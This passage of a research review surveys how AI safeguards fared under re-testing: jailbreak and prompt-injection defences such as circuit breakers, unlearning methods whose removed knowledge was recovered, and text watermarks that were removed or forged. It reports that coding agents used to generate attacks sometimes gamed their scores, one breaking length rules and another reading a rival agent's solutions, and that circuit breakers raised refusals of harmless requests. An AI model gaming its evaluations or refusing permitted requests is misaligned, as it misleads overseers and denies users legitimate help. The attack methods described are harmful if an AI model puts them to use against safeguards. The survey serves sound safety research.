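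At about the same time, independent researchers at Confirm Labs looked at how circuit breakers affected ordinary users. They gave the Llama 3 model harmless requests written to sound suspicious. It refused 4% of the requests without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the same requests, and GPT-4o refused 1.5%.

Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise for Llama 3, from 2.2% to 6.2%, using ordinary chatbot conversations. When Confirm Labs tried such conversations, it also found a small rise, from 5.5% to 9%. Both results are probably right. Most users would rarely notice the circuit breakers, except when asking harmless questions that mention drugs or explosives.

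The extra refusals also make the builders' low attack success rates harder to interpret. Refusing more borderline requests of every kind is the easiest way to stop more attacks, so it may account for some of the improvement. The Confirm Labs researchers made this point but still called circuit breakers a major step forward. They also broke the model with their own attacks, though a critic noted that they had developed and tested one of these on a single request.

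The evidence most relevant to a hosted model came in August 2024 from Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced, paid testers only a chat window. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading language models before their release. Each could send unlimited messages but had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request independently. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o also judged the answer harmful.

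The testers used 240 requests from HarmBench to attack four defences, all on versions of Llama 3 8B. Two were circuit breakers and Cygnet. The others were latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations during training, and DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open defences and counted a success if any attack worked. For Cygnet, they quoted its builders' own results.

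| Defence | Human testers | Automated attacks | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (builders' tests) | 16.5 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |

Cygnet had looked stronger than plain circuit breakers in automated tests, but people broke it more often. Scores against automated attacks were therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would resist human attacks.

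Li and colleagues warn that the table is not a fair comparison between people and automated attacks. The people had several turns, while the automated attacks had one, but two of the automated attacks needed white-box access, which the people did not have. People also cost far more, since a first attempt at all 240 requests can take up to 120 hours of paid work for each defence. The researchers suspect this expense is why most builders use only automated attacks. The checking was stricter for the human results, so those figures are probably too low.

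About 92% of the successful human attacks on these four defences took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so most of the successes against circuit breakers probably do not contradict that claim. But people normally use chatbots over several turns, and a safeguard that works for only one turn would be of little use in a real product.

Gray Swan, the start-up behind circuit breakers, gave Scale AI permission to test Cygnet. Scale AI told the builders of all the defences about its results before publishing. It then released 537 successful conversations for other researchers to use, leaving out the models' answers and the most sensitive requests. The conversations cover all the defences it tested, including a model that had undergone unlearning, from which the testers also recovered some of the removed knowledge.

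### Twelve defences in 2025

By October 2025, builders had published many more defences for language models and had tested most of them with fixed lists of old attacks or with standard automated ones. Nasr and colleagues saw this as the mistake image researchers had made years earlier. The group included Carlini, who had worked on all three of the image studies, and Florian Tramèr, along with researchers from universities and rival laboratories.

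Three of the 12 defences tested add instructions to the model's prompt, and another three, including circuit breakers, train the model further. Four are separate filters that screen for attacks. The last two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

To test circuit breakers, the researchers trained one language model to write attacks on another. The attacking model received the method section of the defence's paper, generated a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again. With 32 sessions of five tries for each request, it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

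This result is harder for the builders to answer than the earlier ones. The attacks were ordinary text, so the objection to the Munich test does not apply, and unlike most of Scale AI's attacks, they did not depend on a long conversation. However, the attacking model used the target's output probabilities, which a chat window does not show. A defender of circuit breakers could also argue that 160 tries at a harmful request would get a customer banned from a well-monitored service.

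Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on known attacks, which did not prepare the models for new ones. That explanation fits the other two trained defences better than circuit breakers, whose developers deliberately trained on harmful answers instead of attacks. The re-tests leave largely unexplained why a method designed to work regardless of the attack still depends on which attack is used.

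The builders' tests of the other defences had also missed a great deal. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. MELON, one of the two with a hidden check, let through 76% of attacks on one model even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Staff at Google DeepMind helped to break Google's own filter, Model Armor, which let through about 90% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it.

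PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still let through 71% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 100% for the same model with no defence. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Circuit breakers had likewise looked better against attacks but made ordinary use worse. The researchers still thought filters were worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

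For the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, they had to trick an AI assistant through text it would read while doing a task for somebody else. They beat every challenge, but in most of the defended set-ups that the paper lists, fewer than one submission in ten worked. The contest found so many flaws because many people kept trying, and a defence has to stop even the best of them.

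On each of the 29 set-ups that both people and an automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 tries. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each set-up and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29, and the search did about as well as they did. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

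Nasr and colleagues later presented the study at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference. Like the earlier re-tests, the study involved people who had also built defences. Chawin Sitawarin, who developed the automated search, had helped to build StruQ, another of the 12 targets. David Wagner, Carlini's co-author in 2017 and 2018, had helped to build both StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

The circuit breaker team also knew a great deal about attacks. Besides the three who had worked on the automated jailbreak of 2023, it included Maksym Andriushchenko, who earlier in 2024 had led a study that jailbroke leading models with simple adaptive attacks. Nathaniel Li of Scale AI had led the paper that introduced the unlearning method his own testers later defeated. All these people knew how to attack defences, yet they built defences that failed, so lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason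 builders overrate their work.

### Whether AI agents can do the re-testing

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defences they attacked. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. If they were right, re-testing will always depend on a few experts, and there will never be enough of them to check every new defence.

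*Claudini* (2026), a study by researchers at MATS, Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen, partly tests that claim. The researchers gave AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and their past results. An agent would propose a new algorithm, write the code, run it with a fixed amount of computing power, check the score and start again, usually for about 100 rounds. All of this was white-box work on open-weight models.

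One target was an OpenAI model that filters messages by labelling them safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm got past the filter 47.5% of the time. Algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got past it 75% and 80% of the time. These figures are imprecise because there were only 40 requests, but the two runs produced quite different algorithms, and both did far better than the human-made ones.

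The agents did even better against Meta SecAlign. Their best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases with the larger version of the model, while the best human-made algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed their algorithms on other models, for an abstract exercise unrelated to hidden instructions.

That makes the result impressive, but it also means that the agents broke this defence by building a better general-purpose attack. They had not studied the defence and worked out where it was weak, which is what Tramèr and colleagues said a machine could not do. A closer test of that ability is AutoAdvExBench (2025), a benchmark by Carlini, Tramèr, Nasr and others in which agents try to break 75 defences for image classifiers. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of the real defences and 75% of simpler ones in the style of security competitions.

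The agents also depended heavily on human work. Most of their progress came from combining published algorithms and adjusting the settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new idea. The agents did much worse when the researchers took away the library and left them only one old algorithm and access to the internet. The researchers suspect that the set-up was part of the reason, since an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea. They regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and developers have released stronger models since then.

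So the 2020 claim no longer holds in every case. An agent can now produce attacks that beat the best published ones, and *Claudini* recommends that builders treat surviving such an agent as the minimum for a believable claim that a defence works. This test would have caught the flaw in Meta SecAlign before publication. It would not replace people, because the crowd did much better than the automated search in 2025.

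The agents also needed supervision, because they sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving their attacks. After about 95 rounds against the OpenAI filter, Claude began breaking the rules, for example by exceeding the length limit, and its apparent gains disappeared on new requests. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers restarted that run from an earlier point. Nasr and colleagues had seen their attacking model exploit its scoring in a similar way, and checked every successful attack by hand.

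## Unlearning: removed knowledge that came back

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it, so that a jailbreak can't bring it out. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted text. Retraining a large model without that text costs too much, so most unlearning methods try to approximate this result by adjusting the trained model.

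### Hiding and removing

If a model fails questions on a topic after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that ordinary questions do not reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Their example is a fact nobody could guess, that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. A method has removed this fact if the weights would have come out the same had the right answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In the notation of information theory,

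I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer. The quantity I, mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is above zero, the weights still carry a trace of the answer, and somebody may find a way to read it.

Hiding knowledge instead of removing it may be good enough for a closed model, as long as customers cannot undo it. Anybody can retrain an open-weight model, so safety there depends on how hard the hidden knowledge is to recover.

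### Who's Harry Potter

In October 2023 two Microsoft employees announced what they believed was the first effective unlearning technique for models that generate text. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked at which words it became more likely to produce. For each possible next word they then computed

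generic score = original score − α × max(0, score after extra training − original score)

with α set to 5, which pushes down the words that the books make more likely. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Together these gave an estimate of what a model that had never read the books would write next, and they trained Llama 2 to write that. The finished model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball".

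The final training took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for Meta's original training. Eldan and Russinovich claimed to "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". On 300 prompts, the model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its general abilities barely changed. They had found a few leaks themselves, such as the model still including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They warned that a determined tester might find more, and released the model so that people could try.

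Several groups tested Microsoft's claim. Leo Schwinn, who later re-tested circuit breakers, and colleagues used white-box access to get correct facts about the characters out of the model (*Soft Prompt Threats*, 2024). Later the same month, three participants in the MATS fellowship and two researchers at MIT published a broader evaluation, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They found that some of Microsoft's claim held up. The model's familiarity score was 77% below the original's, and it stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian.

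But the model answered Harry Potter trivia questions about as well as the original did, and slightly better when the answers were short. Lynch and colleagues suggested that the familiarity score favoured the method, because a model scores highly by using words specific to the books and the training had taught it to avoid those words. They also found that the method had made the model worse at related subjects, such as English mythology.

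The trivia result is better evidence than another of the eight tests, in which the researchers trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books. That brought its familiarity score close to the original's, but the model could have learned some of the material from those sentences. Lynch and colleagues may not have been the first to try trivia, since they based their questions on experiments in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which came out in the same month as Microsoft's paper. Eldan helped Lynch's team with advice and evaluation prompts.

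The smallest test took one person, a 2019 iMac and about a dozen prompts. Adam Shostack of the University of Washington counted two explicit mentions of Harry Potter in the first ten answers (*The Boy Who Survived*, 2024). One of them credited the books to Terry Pratchett. That is enough to disprove the Microsoft paper's claim to "erase" the books, though such a garbled answer is little evidence of how much of them was left. Shostack had not read the whole paper first and thought this had helped, because he would otherwise have assumed that the builders had dealt with a word like "muggle" and would not have tried it.

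### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Harry Potter was a convenient test case, but the more serious purpose of unlearning is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In March 2024 Li and colleagues, a consortium led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, published a benchmark for this called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry cost more than $200,000 to write. They cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that the benchmark does not itself serve as a manual.

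The same paper introduced an unlearning method. One version of the paper calls it CUT, but it became known as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Like circuit breakers, which came three months later, RMU changes a model's activations. Before training, the developers pick a random direction and keep it fixed. Training then minimises

(distance between new activations and a large fixed vector in that direction)² on hazardous text + α × (distance between new and old activations)² on other text

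The first term scrambles the model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up, and the second keeps everything else unchanged. The finished model produces gibberish when asked about a hazardous topic.

CUT reduced the accuracy of a small model, Zephyr 7B, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method was less precise on nearby subjects, and accuracy on ordinary virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

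Li and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge by training probes on the model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, and the researchers took this as a sign that their method did not merely hide the information. They then tried the automated jailbreak that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It broke the original version of a larger model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This jailbreak test used only two prompts.

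The researchers designed the method for closed models, and they themselves reported that further training on cybersecurity text brought the removed knowledge back in an open model.

### How much came back

In July 2024 Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai posted an informal note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, after a few days' work in the MATS programme. Arditi had just led the study that found a single direction behind refusals. He and Chughtai found that RMU mostly worked by flooding the activations with what they called "junk". When they removed the junk, the model wrote coherently about hazardous topics again, and much of its accuracy returned. They expressed this as a share of what unlearning had taken away, which is a good general measure of recovery:

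recovery = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

The value ranges from 0%, where nothing came back, to 100%, where everything did. The same calculation works for methods without retraining, like Arditi and Chughtai's. They recovered about 71% of the loss in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, and thought RMU might have removed the rest at a deeper level.

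RMU's developers replied in the comments. One thanked the critics, explained that the RMU paper had mostly considered attackers without access to the weights, and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. Another said the paper had already acknowledged the weakness to white-box attacks.

By September the remaining biology knowledge had come back too. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton tested the RMU model its builders had released. They compared it with two models they had trained themselves. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and the other ordinary refusal training on the same dangerous topics.

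The RMU model began at 64.4% on the biology questions and fell to 29.9% after unlearning. Łucki's team then trained it on ten examples of general biology with no hazardous content, and accuracy rose to 61.6%. The recovery is therefore

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 = 92%

Applying the same sum to their other published accuracies gives this table.

| What the testers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
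|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ten harmless examples | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| Removed directions from the activations | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Disabled a small share of the weights | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Added an optimised text to the prompt | 70% | 47% | 58% |

The 101% means the model did very slightly better than before unlearning. Łucki's team reached that figure by removing a separate direction at each layer. When they removed the same direction at every layer, they recovered about 70%, much as Arditi and Chughtai had. So the unlearning that had looked deeper in biology had mostly hidden the knowledge better.

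RMU did worse than plain refusal training in every row. The comparison may be a little unfair to RMU, because the testers had trained the other two models on multiple-choice questions in the benchmark's format. NPO resisted best but did more damage to general knowledge, lowering the score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

Łucki and colleagues also explained why the automated jailbreak had failed when RMU's developers tried it. RMU's noise disrupts the search that the attack relies on, so when the attack fails, the knowledge seems to be gone even if it isn't. After the testers adapted the attack to RMU, it worked. Defenses that blocked gradients had given the same false reassurance about image classifiers in 2018.

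These findings contradict the builders' suggestion that the knowledge was no longer there to recall, but not what they had said about open models. The findings also don't show that a criminal could easily use the recovered model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is only an indirect measure of practical help, and with the optimised text added, the model's written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

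### Did retraining teach it again?

Retraining may teach a model the removed knowledge again rather than reveal that it was still there. Feng, Xu and colleagues make this case in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They show that some tests put substantial new information into the model, and argue that this undermines the claim that unlearning is shallow. Zico Kolter, one of the co-authors, had helped build circuit breakers. The UK AI Security Institute lists the paper on its website.

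The objection has some force against the Harry Potter retraining test, less against the ten harmless examples, and almost none against removing directions from the activations, which adds no facts. It also matters for Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that retraining on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to give harmful output, because articles on a related subject might contain part of the answer.

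Aghyad Deeb, a Harvard student in the MATS programme, and Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, designed a test to meet this objection. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group rises, the model must still have held those answers, because the retraining cannot have taught them.

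Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, and retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in its main training. The figure stayed high even when they made the unlearning strong enough to damage the model's other abilities. Their 88% is a ratio of the two models' accuracies after retraining, which gives higher values than the recovery measure above. If the original model scored 64.4%, a model that only guessed would still get 39% on this ratio. With the accuracies from Łucki's test, a ratio of 88% would still correspond to a recovery of about 78%.

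Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays that they had taught the model just before unlearning. For two of the three methods, retraining brought back less than 35%. Many unlearning studies use facts taught in this way because this makes it easy to know exactly what the model has seen. They warn that such studies may make a method look stronger than it would be on knowledge from the main training. Their own test could also miss hidden knowledge, since retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact in a different way.

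### Knowledge restored by compression

Also in October 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that a model could recover removed knowledge without any retraining. Quantization stores each of a model's weights less precisely, and is commonly used to shrink models so they run on cheaper hardware. In one example, an unlearned model again held about 89% of the removed knowledge after quantization.

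The cause is rounding. Suppose a weight is 0.312 before unlearning and 0.318 after it. Both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place, which erases the change. Builders keep such changes small because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. A user who rounds the weights only to make the file smaller could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

### What a chat window can recover

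People who can only send prompts have had less success. Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%, an increase that is possible only if accuracy starts below about 5.5%. Łucki and colleagues describe the knowledge they recovered this way as moderate in amount. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* covers eight methods and reports that RMU withstood its prompts, while accuracy under another method, ELM, rose back to 57.3% in one case.

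RMU's builders had claimed that it protected mainly against this kind of user, so these results partly support their claim. However, Scale AI's paid testers extracted some of the removed knowledge through conversation alone.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some of RMU's developers were already working on the problem of open weights. In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, their method, TAR, simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts it so that the safeguard survives them. They called it the first method to prove robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

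The last four words limit the claim considerably. Deeb and Roger note that the TAR paper itself shows the method is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular form of retraining that takes little compute and changes only a small number of weights. Łucki and colleagues observe that TAR can stop some retraining attacks but does nothing against others.

In December 2024 a group from Princeton and Google published a re-evaluation of such defences, On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning away refusals, was the first author, and Nicholas Carlini was a co-author. The group warned that these defences are so hard to test that results can easily make them seem more durable than they are. TAR's builders had talked to Qi, Carlini and three of their co-authors while writing the TAR paper, and thanked them in it.

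Much depends on which test settings are fair. Anyone who retrains a model has to choose how fast it learns, how long it trains, on what text, and which weights may change. A builder can try only some combinations, while an attacker needs just one that works. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, another defence against retraining, and after a long search through the settings they got the protected model to the same accuracy as an unprotected one. A builder can reasonably answer that a defence still makes attacks harder if it forces attackers into a long search.

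### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids the need to remove dangerous material later, because the model never learns it. Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering as impractical, given the size of the data sets. In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* presented it as a working safeguard for open-weight models and claimed that it resists retraining. The team, which included people at the UK AI Security Institute, ran its own long retraining tests before publishing. RMU's builders had also tried retraining, but they treated their method's failure as outside their claim.

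Filtering cannot help with a model that people have already downloaded, because developers have to decide what to leave out before they train it. Li and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that users could restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it. Those users would have to find the material and pay for the training, whereas ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of RMU.

### The position in 2026

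Research from 2026 gives little reason to think that adjusting a finished model has become reliable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026), a survey, still treats the test by Łucki's team as the most thorough of its kind and repeats the team's conclusion that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares thirteen methods, notes that methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights, may suppress an answer but leave the underlying knowledge intact.

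It is also unclear which method is best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods like NPO better resist retraining on the forgotten subject, while those that scramble activations, as RMU does, better resist retraining on other subjects. Łucki's results suggest the opposite for other subjects, since ten harmless examples restored more knowledge after RMU than after NPO. But those examples were about biology, which is not far from the forgotten subject.

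Testing has improved more clearly than the unlearning methods have. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) keeps the plain benchmark questions but also scores each method by the most successful of several jailbreaks. A method that only changes how a model responds to the usual wording would score badly on the jailbreak test.

### Why academics did this work

Nearly all the people who found these flaws worked at universities or in MATS, largely because the models' weights were public. Retraining a model or looking at its activations requires the weights, and Microsoft and the RMU team had both put theirs online. Arditi and Chughtai thanked the RMU team for doing so. The models were also small enough for a university budget, and nobody needed a company's permission to test them or publish the results.

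According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public documents do not suggest that the leading companies releasing open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards. It adds that Meta generally publishes no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

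## Watermarks: limits proved by theorists, tools released by a hobbyist

A watermark is a mark placed in a model's output so that a teacher, newspaper or social network can later tell that a machine made it. Unlike refusal training, circuit breakers and unlearning, it isn't meant to keep the model from giving a harmful answer. A watermark can fail if somebody removes it from machine-made work, or if the detector finds one in work the model never produced, either by accident or because somebody forged it.

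### A secret list of words

The text watermark that researchers have attacked most came from the University of Maryland in January 2023. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking program uses the previous one to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model therefore picks green tokens unusually often where many words would do, but its choice doesn't change where one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

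Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone who can rebuild the lists can count the green tokens, without access to the model. If g of a text's T tokens are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is roughly how much that number varies by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, a person who knows nothing about the lists would use about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A text with 90 scores about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. If somebody rewords the text until 62 green tokens remain, the score drops to about 2.0 and the detector no longer flags it.

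In the builders' own test, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text. The builders also warned that a person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green could trigger a false alarm, and suggested counting each phrase only once.

They also considered removal. If half the vocabulary is green and an attacker who knows the lists perfectly changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text, the score is still about 6.3. They concluded that removing the mark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more. Later attacks don't contradict that calculation, but a paraphrasing program can easily change more than a quarter of a text.

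### Rewording by machine

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, from the same department, tried this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They took 1,000 watermarked passages of about 300 tokens each and set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages. Before paraphrasing, it caught 99.8% of the watermarked passages. It caught 80.7% after one pass through a paraphrasing program and 54.6% after one pass through a different program. Repeated paraphrasing lowered the rate to 9.7% in one test. The watermark's builders had tried only a weaker attack, which replaced scattered words and left the rest alone.

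People rated about 70% of one program's paraphrases as preserving the content well and 89% as well written, so an attacker who cared about accuracy would have to check the result. After the attack, the detector did no better than guessing on short passages of 50 or 100 tokens. Access to the detector's scores also helped the attacker. When Sadasivan and colleagues could keep whichever version scored lowest, detection fell from 99.8% to 4.0%.

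The builders responded with a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). It keeps the same score but studies variants of the watermark, including ones that use several preceding tokens to choose each green list.

### A bound on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also worked out how good any detector of machine-written text could be. Their bound uses two quantities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different the two kinds of text are. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. TV is 0 if people and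 machines write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

Whatever threshold a detector uses, the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Taking the area under the best possible curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at the same false alarm rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

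The argument that detection will keep getting harder also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this in simulated text and in estimates for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but they acknowledge that TV is extremely difficult to measure for real writing. They also point out that a watermark raises TV by making machine text less like human text, so the limit for watermarked text can be close to 1. The limit therefore matters for watermarks mainly after rewording has removed most of that difference.

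A reply came from the same university within weeks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but apply it to several texts from one source. With TV = 0.1, a single text allows an AUROC of only about 0.6. But the distance between two collections of texts grows with the size of the collections and approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of texts that the best possible detector needs grows in proportion to

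(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − desired AUROC))

so halving TV means collecting four times as many. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot, where an investigator can gather many posts.

Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect in the same way. In the earlier example, rewording left 62 green tokens out of 200, or 31%, and a score of 2.0. A 1,000-token text with the same share of green tokens would score about 4.4, high enough for the detector to flag it.

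The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how much text the user has. A platform may have thousands of posts from an account, while a teacher may have one short essay. The simplest form of the reply also assumes that every text comes from the same source, which fails if a person mixes their own writing with a machine's. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) covers both results and points out that paraphrasing can still make detection difficult.

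### Watermarks in the Sand

In November 2023, a team led from Harvard University published *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). The team calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the work. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. The team proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

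The proof assumes that the attacker can do two things. The first is to tell whether a new answer to a prompt is as good as the original. The second is to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality and that, with enough of them, can lead from one good answer to almost any other. Such an attacker can, with high probability, turn a watermarked answer into an unmarked one that is at least as good, without having the secret key or even knowing which watermark was used.

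The proof relies on the need to avoid false alarms. A detector that rarely flags human work can treat only a small share of all good answers as watermarked. After enough changes, the attacker's text no longer depends on the answer it started from, so the detector is about as likely to flag it as it is to flag text unrelated to the model.

The first assumption is plausible because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to become more plausible as models improve. The second fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but then no watermark is possible, because there is no choice of words in which to hide one.

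A more practical limitation is that the new answer may say something different from the original. It only has to answer the prompt equally well, like another essay that would get the same grade. That would satisfy a student who wants to cheat, but not someone who needs to keep a particular statement.

The researchers also tried the idea on three text watermarks, using Llama 2 7B. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the Maryland watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

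The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues think can still keep machine text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this weaker kind of claim when they estimated how many tokens an attacker must change. The theorem does not refute their estimate, but it gives reason to doubt that any watermark could stop a determined attacker.

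### Forged watermarks

Forgery can do more harm than removal, because it lets someone attribute an offensive text to a company whose model never wrote it. In an early demonstration, Sadasivan and colleagues sent a watermarked model a million queries, estimated its green lists for 181 common words, and used the estimates to help a person write text that the detector classified as the model's.

In February 2024, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich, showed how to automate watermark forgery. The researchers learned enough about a watermark from a model's ordinary answers to forge it in more than 80% of attempts. The queries cost less than $50 at the ChatGPT prices of the time, and after that an attacker could forge any number of texts. Jovanović and colleagues attacked a variant that researchers had thought safe from forgery and that the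 Maryland builders had recommended in their second paper. The attack needed only black-box access to the model and no access to the detector, but they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the watermark's design except the secret key.

The same information also helped remove the watermark. According to Jovanović and colleagues, the builders had concluded that their best variants could withstand removal if the text was long enough. On long texts, an ordinary paraphrasing program almost never removed the mark, but with the stolen information it succeeded more than 80% of the time. This result contradicts the builders' conclusion much more directly than the earlier paraphrasing tests contradict their first paper. At the time, the ETH researchers knew of no company using a text watermark, so they did not think anybody could abuse their results yet.

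Later work suggests that the 80% figure does not apply to every watermark. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) compares the 2024 forgery method with an improved one. On a watermark called Unbiased, with the detector set to flag 1% of human texts, the older method's forgeries passed as genuine 5% to 9% of the time, and the newer method's 18% to 20%. *MarkSec* (2026), a benchmark, uses two measures of successful removal. They give conflicting results on whether stealing a watermark's rules helps, and on one of them all the listed stealing methods did worse than plain paraphrasing.

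### The removal contest

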